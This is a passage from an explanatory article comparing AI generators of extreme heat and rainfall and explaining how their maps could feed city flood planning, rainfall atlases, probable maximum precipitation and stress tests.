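If one city has 100 extremely hot days and a second city is also extremely hot on 60 of them, χ is 0.6. The discriminator receives an extra map that gives more weight to places with a high χ. This helps the discriminator detect when a generator makes each place hot at the right rate but makes the wrong places hot at the same time. Liu and colleagues compared DeepX-GAN with the same kind of network without this weighting, which makes the effect of the weighting easier to see.

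Liu and colleagues used 1,000 simulated years from CESM2, a physics-based climate model, run under fixed pre-industrial conditions. They set aside 660 years. From the other 340, they picked 36 consecutive years at random, about the length of a modern record, and trained the network on them. They repeated this six times with different 36-year periods.

If the climate is stable, each of 37 years is equally likely to be the hottest, so each reserved year has a 1-in-37 chance of being hotter than all 36 training years. The 660 reserved years should therefore contain about 18 such years, which would take centuries to observe in a real record.

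DeepX-GAN passed most of the checks:

- The yearly maximum of the region's average temperature stayed close to the reserved years, even for events expected once in several centuries. The network without the weighting became increasingly too hot for events rarer than once in 120 years.
- A GEV distribution fitted to the same 36 years gave a much wider range of estimates, depending on which years it used.
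- The generated hot areas reached higher intensities than those in training but stayed within the range of the reserved years. The comparison network produced hot areas covering more than 19% of the region, larger than any in the 660 years.
- DeepX-GAN also came closer to the reserved years in how often pairs of places were extremely hot together.

Liu and colleagues argue that hot areas larger than any in the reserved simulation are unlikely to be physically plausible, which is too strict for very rare events. A 1,000-year event has a 52% chance of being absent from a 660-year simulation, so a generator of unseen extremes should sometimes produce events larger than any in a finite record. The comparison is also less certain for rare events, because 660 years contain only about two 300-year events.

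All six runs come from the same simulated climate, so the test can't detect how CESM2 differs from the real climate. It also leaves out warming. Liu and colleagues trained later versions of DeepX-GAN on reanalysis data and on projections for 2065–2100, but nobody can check the unseen extremes from those versions in the same way.

The design of the test carries over to rainfall more easily than the result. A heatwave often covers a large area, so temperatures in one place are a good guide to temperatures in others. DeepX-GAN's cells are about 1.9° wide, roughly 200 km, which is adequate for a heatwave but would average away a cloudburst. Paciorek and Cooley note that studies often find an upper limit for temperature and a heavy tail for rain. A network that extrapolates well towards a limit may do much worse on a heavy tail, which has no limit. Researchers would need centuries of simulated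 storms on a fine grid to repeat the test for rain.

Liu and colleagues' distinction between a "direct hit" and a "near miss" could be useful for storms sooner. A record-breaking extreme is a direct hit if it strikes the chosen place and a near miss if it strikes only a neighbour. If extremes fell independently on a block of nine cells, each with a 1-in-37 chance, about 12% of the record events in the block would hit the central cell. DeepX-GAN produced a higher share of direct hits across nearly 63% of the region, because heat extremes spread over neighbouring cells. Local rainstorms would probably produce more near misses, so a town's record could look reassuring only because the worst storms hit neighbouring areas.

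### Searching thousands of simulated winters

Researchers were searching large sets of simulations for unprecedented weather well before the current AI generators. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) used a method called UNSEEN in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*. They collected thousands of winter months from a physics-based climate model that the UK Met Office had started many times from slightly different conditions. For January alone, they had 4,200 simulated months to compare with 35 real ones. Many were wetter in southeast England than any observed before January 2014, and several exceeded that month's record too. They estimated a 7% chance each winter of breaking a monthly record there, or about 52% over ten years, and a 34% chance each winter of breaking one in at least one of four English regions. To check the model, they cut its output into series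 as long as the real record and compared their average, spread, asymmetry and tail weight with the observed values. They used only regions where all four observed values fell within the middle 95% of the simulated ones. Passing this check doesn't prove that the model simulates the most extreme rainfall correctly, and Thompson and colleagues warn that using a single climate model may make the results overconfident. The UK government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

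The search needs no special technique for producing extremes because the climate model runs long enough for some to occur. However, this takes a lot of computing, especially on a fine grid. The monthly totals in the UK study came from a model with atmospheric grid cells 60 km wide, which is adequate for a wet January but too coarse for a violent thunderstorm.

PrecipHENS applies the same approach with an AI weather model. In *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026) used it to generate 1,008 European winters. Most of the team work for JBA, a British flood-risk group, and two work for Nvidia, whose software and processors ran the model.

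The researchers began with the weather on eight consecutive days in November 2023. For each day they made nine slightly different starting states and ran each one through 14 versions of the AI model that differed only in their initial random weights, for a total of 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 runs. By December, small differences had grown enough that the runs were no longer forecasts of that particular winter. The model doesn't output rainfall, so a second network estimated it from 20 other weather variables. The whole set took about 112 hours on a single graphics processor, or proportionally less time on several.

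The maps have cells 0.25° wide. Each cell covers nearly 500 square kilometres in the Elbe basin in Germany and the Czech Republic, where the researchers tested the maps.

### How wide the range was, and where it was wrong

Ashcroft and colleagues compared PrecipHENS with 44 years of past winters and with 1,000 winters from a statistical generator of a type insurers use. That generator changes the severity and location of real storms but keeps the historical relationships between places.

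PrecipHENS reproduced the map of average winter rain, the number of wet days and how quickly the link between extremes at different places weakens with distance. A river model then turned its rain and temperature into flows for more than 1,300 catchments. The flows had realistic averages and extremes, and high water reached places along the Elbe in a plausible order.

To compare the variety of extreme days, the researchers reduced each rain map to two numbers that together capture about 68% of the variation in past extreme days. They plotted the days on a plane, divided it into squares and counted how many squares contained at least one day:

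| Source of the winters | Number of winters | Share of squares filled |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 44 | 18.8% |
| Statistical generator | 1,000 | 50.1% |
| PrecipHENS | 1,008 | 80.9% |

The past record covers far fewer winters than PrecipHENS does, so it would fill fewer squares even if PrecipHENS copied the recorded climate perfectly. PrecipHENS clearly produces more variety than the statistical generator, which is the fairer comparison. Ashcroft and colleagues caution that varied storms aren't necessarily physically plausible. A model that produced impossible storms could fill even more squares.

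They also looked at one extreme day near Dresden, 21 December 2023, after the AI model's training period ended in 2015. Of the eight most similar days from the statistical generator, seven had almost the same rain pattern as the real one, while the eight from PrecipHENS varied more. The comparison favours PrecipHENS somewhat, since the statistical generator works from a record that includes this storm and would be expected to repeat it. But it shows that the AI model could produce similar storms without having trained on that one.

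PrecipHENS was too dry in the wettest parts of the basin and slightly too warm, and it produced too many one-day wet spells. Average river flows were consistently too low. These biases were modest compared with the normal variation between winters, but they matter for floods because a river often rises after several wet days in a row. For rare events, PrecipHENS also tended to give more rain than estimates from the past record in places with mild extremes, and less in places with severe ones.

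Those estimates are uncertain. The researchers fitted Gumbel distributions to both sets of winters, which fixes the shape of the tail in advance. This makes the estimates steadier but prevents the test from showing whether PrecipHENS has the right tail shape.

Ashcroft and colleagues produced the "past rainfall" in these comparisons by running the ERA5 reanalysis through the same rain network that PrecipHENS uses, not from rain gauges. This makes it easier to isolate errors in the simulated weather, but if the network makes every cloudburst too weak, the past and simulated rainfall will both have that error. The team calibrated the river model against measured flows, which can compensate for some errors in the rain but doesn't remove them.

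The team calls the study a proof of concept. It covers one basin and one season, and a wider choice of starting dates would probably increase the variety. The AI models are openly available, but the full code is proprietary, so outsiders would have to rebuild parts of the system to check the results.

### The generators side by side

The four methods produce different things, so their scores can't be ranked directly:

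| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Where its extremes come from | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η-learning | Pairs of coarse and detailed maps, many more coarse maps, and statistics of peaks | One detailed daily rain map for each coarse map | The reference distribution that the user supplies | Left out most detailed maps but kept all the peaks, then compared with 25 years of maps |
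| StormGen | An archive of complete storms, the first hours of a storm, and the user's settings | Many hourly versions of the rest of the storm | Patterns learned from other storms, guided by the settings | Removed 96 extreme storm windows, including Harvey |
| DeepX-GAN | About 36 summers of daily temperature maps | 30-day sequences of heat maps | The learned distribution, with extra weight on places that get extremes together | Compared with 660 reserved years of a climate simulation, six times |
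| PrecipHENS | An AI weather model, a rain network and starting weather | Daily rain and temperature for whole winters | Chance combinations in a large number of simulated winters | Compared with past statistics, a statistical generator and river flows |

η-learning is the only one that lets a user set the distribution of peaks directly. A planner with a trusted estimate of the 100-year rainfall could build it into the training, whereas PrecipHENS would produce whatever rainfall its weather model makes. The price is that η-learning can't warn the planner when the estimate is wrong. Chang and Sapsis suggest presenting the assumed tail openly as a hypothesis, with tests of how the maps change when it changes.

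Unlike the published η-learning maps, StormGen and PrecipHENS both generate rain that develops over time. StormGen generates it hour by hour on a fine grid but must be given the beginning of a storm. PrecipHENS generates whole winters, along with the temperatures that determine snowmelt, but its grid cells are about 50 times larger than StormGen's.

DeepX-GAN had the strictest test of frequency, and researchers could test η-learning in a similar way. They could train it on 25 years of a long rainfall simulation, estimate the tail from those years alone, and compare the generated storms with those in the remaining centuries. Unlike the published experiments, this would test the assumed tail and the shapes of the storms together, on events whose maps and peaks were both missing from training. Repeating the test with several 25-year periods would also show how much the results depend on which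 storms a region happened to have in those years.

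## From a rain map to a city's decision

Before a city engineer can size a culvert or place a flood gate, someone has to use the rain map to work out how much of the rain runs off, where the water goes, how deep it gets and what it damages. A generated storm is the first input to these calculations, so any error in it carries through to the final result.

### From rainfall to damage

Suppose a city covers 100 square kilometres, about the size of one cell on an η-learning map. Its planners have prepared for 200 mm of rain in a day, but a generated map shows 300 mm. Over the whole city, the extra 100 mm is 10 million cubic metres of water, enough to fill 4,000 Olympic swimming pools.

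Some of the rain soaks into the ground or collects in hollows, and the rest runs off. American engineers often estimate the runoff Q from the rainfall P, both in millimetres, with the curve number method:

$$Q=\frac{(P-0.2S)^2}{P+0.8S}$$

S is how much water the ground can retain. With an S of 64 mm, which is plausible for a suburb, 200 mm of rain produces about 140 mm of runoff and 300 mm produces about 235 mm. Rain that is 50% heavier produces 68% more runoff because the ground has already taken up most of what it can hold. Of the extra 10 million cubic metres of rain, about 9.5 million run off.

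A hydraulic model then calculates how this water moves through pipes, channels and streets. Suppose the city's drains and river can carry away the runoff from the smaller storm but no more. The other 9.5 million cubic metres stay behind. If they settle on 10 square kilometres of low ground, the water there will be about 95 cm deep.

To estimate damage, analysts use curves that relate water depth to the loss for each type of building. Small differences in depth can greatly change the loss. If the water is 95 cm deep, a building whose ground floor is 1 m above the street stays dry. If the low ground covered 9 square kilometres instead of 10, the same volume of water would be 106 cm deep and would enter the building.

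Finally, the city has to decide whether to spend money. Suppose a storage basin costs $100 million and would prevent $500 million of damage in the 300 mm storm. If that storm has a 1% chance each year, the basin prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year, or $250 million over 50 years, ignoring interest and inflation. If the chance is 0.2%, the rain map and the flood are the same, but the basin prevents an average of only $50 million of damage over 50 years and isn't worth building on those grounds.

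### Bursts that a daily map hides

City drains often fail because of rain that lasts minutes or hours, and a daily total can't show how the rain was spread over the day. For a small area, engineers estimate the peak flow by multiplying the rain's intensity by the area and by the share of rain that runs off. In a neighbourhood of 1 square kilometre where 70% runs off, 150 mm spread evenly over 24 hours produces a flow of 1.2 cubic metres per second, while the same amount in two hours produces 14.6. A drain built for 5 cubic metres per second would overflow only in the second storm.

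That neighbourhood also takes up only a hundredth of an η-learning cell. Each cell has a single rainfall value, so it can't show a cloudburst over one side of town. The two Houston watersheds in the StormGen test would cover about five of these cells.

A flood model therefore needs another round of downscaling, in time as well as space. Glawion, Polz and colleagues (2024) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany show that a network can do this for ordinary reanalysis rain in *Global spatio-temporal downscaling of ERA5 precipitation through generative AI*. Their generative adversarial network, spateGAN-ERA5, turns hourly maps with 24 km cells into 10-minute maps with 2 km cells, so each coarse value becomes 864 detailed ones (12 × 12 × 6). The network learned from German radar measurements for 2009 to 2020, adjusted to match rain gauges, and can generate many different detailed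 versions of the same coarse rain.

The team compared spateGAN-ERA5 with simple interpolation and an older statistical method, rainFARM, on 2021 radar data from Germany, the United States and Australia. In one group of American thunderstorms, only spateGAN-ERA5 produced rain above 25 mm an hour, the range for which the German weather service issues severe warnings. Some of its cloudbursts came at the wrong place or time, but with about the right intensity. It was also the only method with acceptable skill at locating rain heavier than 5 mm an hour across the three countries. Interpolation had a smaller average error in each cell, which Glawion and colleagues attribute mainly to the double penalty for misplaced storms.

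The network produced heavy rain too rarely in Australia and the United States and too often in Germany. It is designed to preserve ERA5's average rainfall, so it inherits ERA5's biases. Errors in the US radar data, which were not adjusted using rain gauges, may explain part of the shortfall there. KIT suggests the maps could help with flood protection in regions that lack detailed weather observations.

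This network can't use an η-learning map directly. spateGAN-ERA5 needs 16 consecutive hours of rain, with rain from local convection separated from rain from large weather systems, but η-learning produces daily maps that don't separate the two. A storm with an artificially heavy tail could also be unlike anything in the Karlsruhe training data, which would again raise the question of whether the network can extrapolate. Neither team has tested the two networks in sequence.

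A user could take the hourly timing of rainfall from the real day behind each coarse map. If a cell received 120 mm that day, with 30 mm in the wettest hour, and the generated total is 240 mm, then doubling every hour would put 60 mm in the wettest one. This is easy to do, but it assumes that a record storm spreads its rain over the day in the same proportions as an ordinary storm. It also can't be done for flow-matching maps, which have no corresponding real day.

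The UK Met Office and the University of Bristol are working on the same problem with simulated climates. Logan, Cotterill and colleagues (2026) note in *Attribution of convective rainfall events using AI-downscaling* that realistic flood modelling needs high-resolution rainfall data, but large sets of pre-industrial climate simulations aren't detailed enough for thunderstorms. They are using CPMGEM, the generator that missed a patch of heavy rain in an earlier comparison, to add the detail for England and Wales. The team plans to check whether the generated extremes are realistic before using the results to estimate how climate change has affected particular storms.

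### A storm somewhere in the region

A city also needs to know how often a storm will hit it. In η-learning's rainfall experiments, the observable is the peak rainfall anywhere on the map, so a 100-year peak is for the whole region, not for any one city.

If the region consists of 50 independent areas, each with a 1% chance per year of its own 100-year rainfall, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

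$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

Somewhere in the region, then, people see a "100-year" storm about two years in every five.

Conversely, suppose the region has a 1% chance each year of a peak above some very high value, and all 50 areas are equally exposed. Each area's own chance is then about 1 in 5,000. A city that used the region's 100-year peak as its own 100-year storm would be building for a storm about 50 times rarer than it intended.

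One hurricane can soak several areas, so they are not independent. If all 50 always got their extremes together, the regional and local frequencies would be equal. A city's true frequency lies somewhere between this case and the independent one. It varies from place to place because the wetter parts of the region probably produce most of the highest peaks.

Sapsis told Chu that an event like Hurricane Katrina happens every 30 to 40 years, and asked what a Katrina that happens every 100 years would be like. An emergency agency could use an answer for the whole Gulf Coast if it were responsible for all of it, but New Orleans would need to know how often such a storm hits the city.

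Recent floods in Texas show how hard these frequencies can be to interpret. According to Inside Climate News' *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk*, four-day rainfall in the towns of Uvalde and Sabinal in July 2026 ranked as a 1,000-year event, a year after another 1,000-year rainfall caused flooding on the Guadalupe River in the same part of the state. With 50 independent areas, at least one would have a 1,000-year rainfall about once in 20 years. A single such event is therefore much less surprising, but the chance of having one in each of two consecutive years would still be about 1 in 400. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a Houston risk firm, told the outlet that the official models appear to underestimate the risk.

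A user could check η-learning's local frequencies by counting. In 10,000 years of generated maps, rain over Memphis should exceed the city's 100-year amount about 100 times, after an adjustment for the difference between a rain gauge and a grid cell. If it exceeded that amount 500 times, the maps would produce extreme rain at Memphis too often, even if their regional peaks matched the reference distribution. Using rain over the city as the observable would avoid this problem if reliable local statistics were available.

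### Rainfall atlases and design storms

American engineers already have an official source of local rainfall statistics, NOAA Atlas 14, which lists how much rain to expect at a given place for durations from 5 minutes to 60 days. Its rarest estimates are for 1,000-year events, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many design standards and floodplain rules refer to the atlas, and most Texas counties and cities require builders to plan for the 100-year storm.

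To use the atlas, an engineer turns one of its values into a design storm. Suppose a city's rules call for the 100-year, 24-hour storm and the atlas gives 200 mm. The engineer spreads the 200 mm over the day in a standard pattern, usually with an intense burst near the middle. If the catchment is large, the engineer also reduces the total, because rain rarely falls as hard over a whole basin as at the storm's centre. The engineer then runs the design storm through a model of the drains. No real storm looks quite like this, but two engineers who follow the same rules get the same storm, and its total has an official probability.

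That probability can change greatly when new data arrive. In 2018, NOAA raised its 100-year, 24-hour rainfall estimate for the Houston area from 13 to 18 inches (330 to 460 mm), and what had counted as a 100-year event became a 25-year event (Claims Journal, 2018). Over 100 square kilometres, the extra 5 inches amounts to nearly 13 million cubic metres of water.

The estimates also vary in age because the atlas has come out in regional volumes since 2004. Among the cities inside η-learning's rectangle, Memphis has estimates from 2004, Atlanta and St. Louis from 2013, and Dallas from 2018. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), dated 20 May, gives summer 2026 as the expected completion date for a thirteenth volume, covering states from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

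The same report shows how a clerical error can hide an extreme. On 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, wrote down 11.10 inches (282 mm) of rain, but the archive had 1.10 inches. NOAA's staff found the handwritten form and corrected the record. They are now searching for other storms that are missing because a gauge broke or nobody digitised the data. Anyone who builds a reference distribution for η-learning from gauge records will have to look for the same kinds of error.

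Atlas 14 assumes that the odds of extreme rain stay constant over time. Its successor, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. The first of its two volumes will estimate present-day rainfall from historical observations and their trends, and the second will use climate models to adjust those estimates for the future. For the second volume, NOAA asks reviewers which levels of global warming they would plan for, from 1.5°C to 5°C. The adjusted estimates could eventually help an η-learning user set a target for one city in a warmer climate.

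The new atlas is running late. NOAA published the Montana trial in September 2024 and planned to release preliminary estimates for the other lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026. As of May 2026, it expected to release them by September. A 60-day public review comes before final publication, and NOAA says Atlas 14 remains the national standard until then. Funding was in doubt in 2025 but returned within days, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025).

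### The most rain that could fall

A 100-year storm is too lenient a test for a large dam or a nuclear plant, so American engineers use the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) instead. NOAA defines it as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, storm size, place and time of year.

The traditional way to estimate it starts with the worst storms on record. Meteorologists scale up each storm's rainfall to match the most moisture the air could plausibly hold. If a storm dropped 400 mm when the air above held the equivalent of 50 mm of water, and the highest plausible value is 65 mm, they multiply the rain by 65/50, which gives 520 mm. They then move the enlarged storms to the catchment, if such storms could occur there, and choose a value at least as high as any of the results.

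This approach presumes that rainfall has an upper limit. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), nobody has yet made a compelling physical or statistical case for one. Actual rainfall could therefore exceed a PMP estimate, and the estimate has no return period. The figures now in use are also decades old, according to NOAA's *Learning from the past*.

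Under the U.S. Code, NOAA must plan for new PMP estimates within six years of the National Academies' report (by 2030) and at least every ten years after that. Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, reported in October that NOAA's public library of historical storms had grown to 40 cases and that the Army Corps of Engineers was adding hundreds more to its own database. The first sets of new kilometre-scale simulations should be complete by early to mid 2027. The project's funding from the 2021 infrastructure law was due to run out in September 2026, and in late 2025 Mahoney didn't know what would replace it.

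Engineers can also estimate probabilities by moving recorded storms. In stochastic storm transposition, the method that Tsao and colleagues compared with StormGen, they shift each storm in a catalogue to many random positions and count how often the catchment gets more than a chosen amount of rain. If a region has four large storms a year, and one random placement in 400 brings more than 200 mm to the catchment, the expected frequency of that much rain is 4/400, or 1% a year.

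η-learning's storms could go into such a catalogue, which would convert a regional frequency into a local one. The user would have to defend the assumption that a storm from one part of the region could have struck another, and the sizes of the largest storms would still depend on the assumed tail. PMP methods at least compare each enlarged storm with the moisture available, which η-learning doesn't do.

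### Design standards and stress tests

A design standard sets how much rain a structure must handle. The city must be able to defend the probability behind it, because the standard determines what everyone has to pay for and how much risk remains. The storage basin, for example, is a good investment if the storm has a 1% chance of happening each year and a bad one if the chance is 0.2%, but the rain map doesn't show which probability is right.

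A stress test examines what a particular storm would do to a city. The storm has to be plausible, but the city doesn't need to know its return period, because the weaknesses the test finds exist whether the storm comes once in 200 years or once in 2,000. The test might show, for example, that an underpass on the only route to the hospital floods first, or that three pumping stations all draw power from one substation on low ground.

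People can use generated storms in stress tests today, once someone has added the missing detail and checked that the rain is physically possible, but people can't yet use them to set design standards. Chang and Sapsis advise testing how much the assumed tail matters. A city could do this by running the same storm with several tails to see which ones make a flood wall overflow. If the wall overflows even with the lightest tail, the conclusion that it is too low for such a storm hardly depends on which tail is right.

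A city can also combine a generated storm with official numbers. For example, it could take the storm's shape from an η-learning map and scale the rain so that the total rainfall over the city matches the 1,000-year value in Atlas 14, adjusted for area. The test would then have an officially supported amount of rain and a more realistic pattern than a uniform design storm. But the 1,000-year label would apply only to that total, not to the storm's shape or the rain upstream.

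### Who uses generated rainfall

No city, utility or insurer appears to have reported using η-learning so far. The method became widely known only in August 2026.

Other kinds of simulated rain are already in use. The British government's flood resilience review drew on simulated winters, and insurers rely on statistical rainfall generators.

The closest example in a city drainage system is in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Researchers there are testing AI systems directly on the wastewater network, according to *Cities in the climate storm*, an April 2026 press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The release describes generators that learn from real measurements and produce synthetic time series, including rare extremes, for training forecasting models. Some models trained only on synthetic data reportedly match the quality of real measurements.

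DFKI's researchers are trying to improve how a network operates rather than decide how large to build it. Andreas Dengel, who heads the Kaiserslautern site, says cities build infrastructure for extremes but run it on average data. An operator who has practised on synthetic cloudbursts might open a gate or empty a storage tank earlier. If the synthetic storm was somewhat unrealistic, the operator can learn from the next real one, but a city can't easily replace a pipe that is too narrow. The release contains no figures for Kaiserslautern and no report that the city has changed its network as a result.

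A separate MIT project on weather extremes is further along in reaching users. Chandler (2026), in *MIT researchers are mapping extreme weather risks*, reports that the project has produced 29 papers, and digital tools and datasets that are "already in use or close to ...".

### Acting before the odds are known

The best reason to use generated storms now is that waiting is also risky. A city that tests itself only against its own record assumes that the record contains the worst that can happen. In Zhengzhou, a drill based on 200 mm of rain in an hour would have looked absurd a year before that much fell. Many precautions also cost little compared with a new drainage system. A hospital can move its generator out of the basement, and a city can change an evacuation route that crosses a low bridge, without knowing the return period of the storm that exposed the problem.

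DFKI calls planning with synthetic data "not an option, but a duty". That claim is too strong, because the evidence doesn't include any city where such planning has reduced damage.

People may also mistake a detailed map for a forecast. η-learning's maps look about equally realistic whether the assumed tail is light or heavy, so a consultant could choose a heavier tail to justify a large project, or a developer a lighter one to justify building on a floodplain, and either would have a convincing map to show. Publishing the assumed tail next to every map would make this kind of misuse harder.

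A town could also look safe in a small set of maps just by chance. If peaks were equally likely in all 12,800 cells of a map, ten randomly chosen extreme storms would have less than a 0.1% chance of putting a peak in the cell over a particular town. For a stress test, planners would have to search many more maps for a direct hit or move a storm over the town. Either way, they would be choosing the storm for the damage it could do, so they couldn't use its frequency in the test to estimate the real odds.
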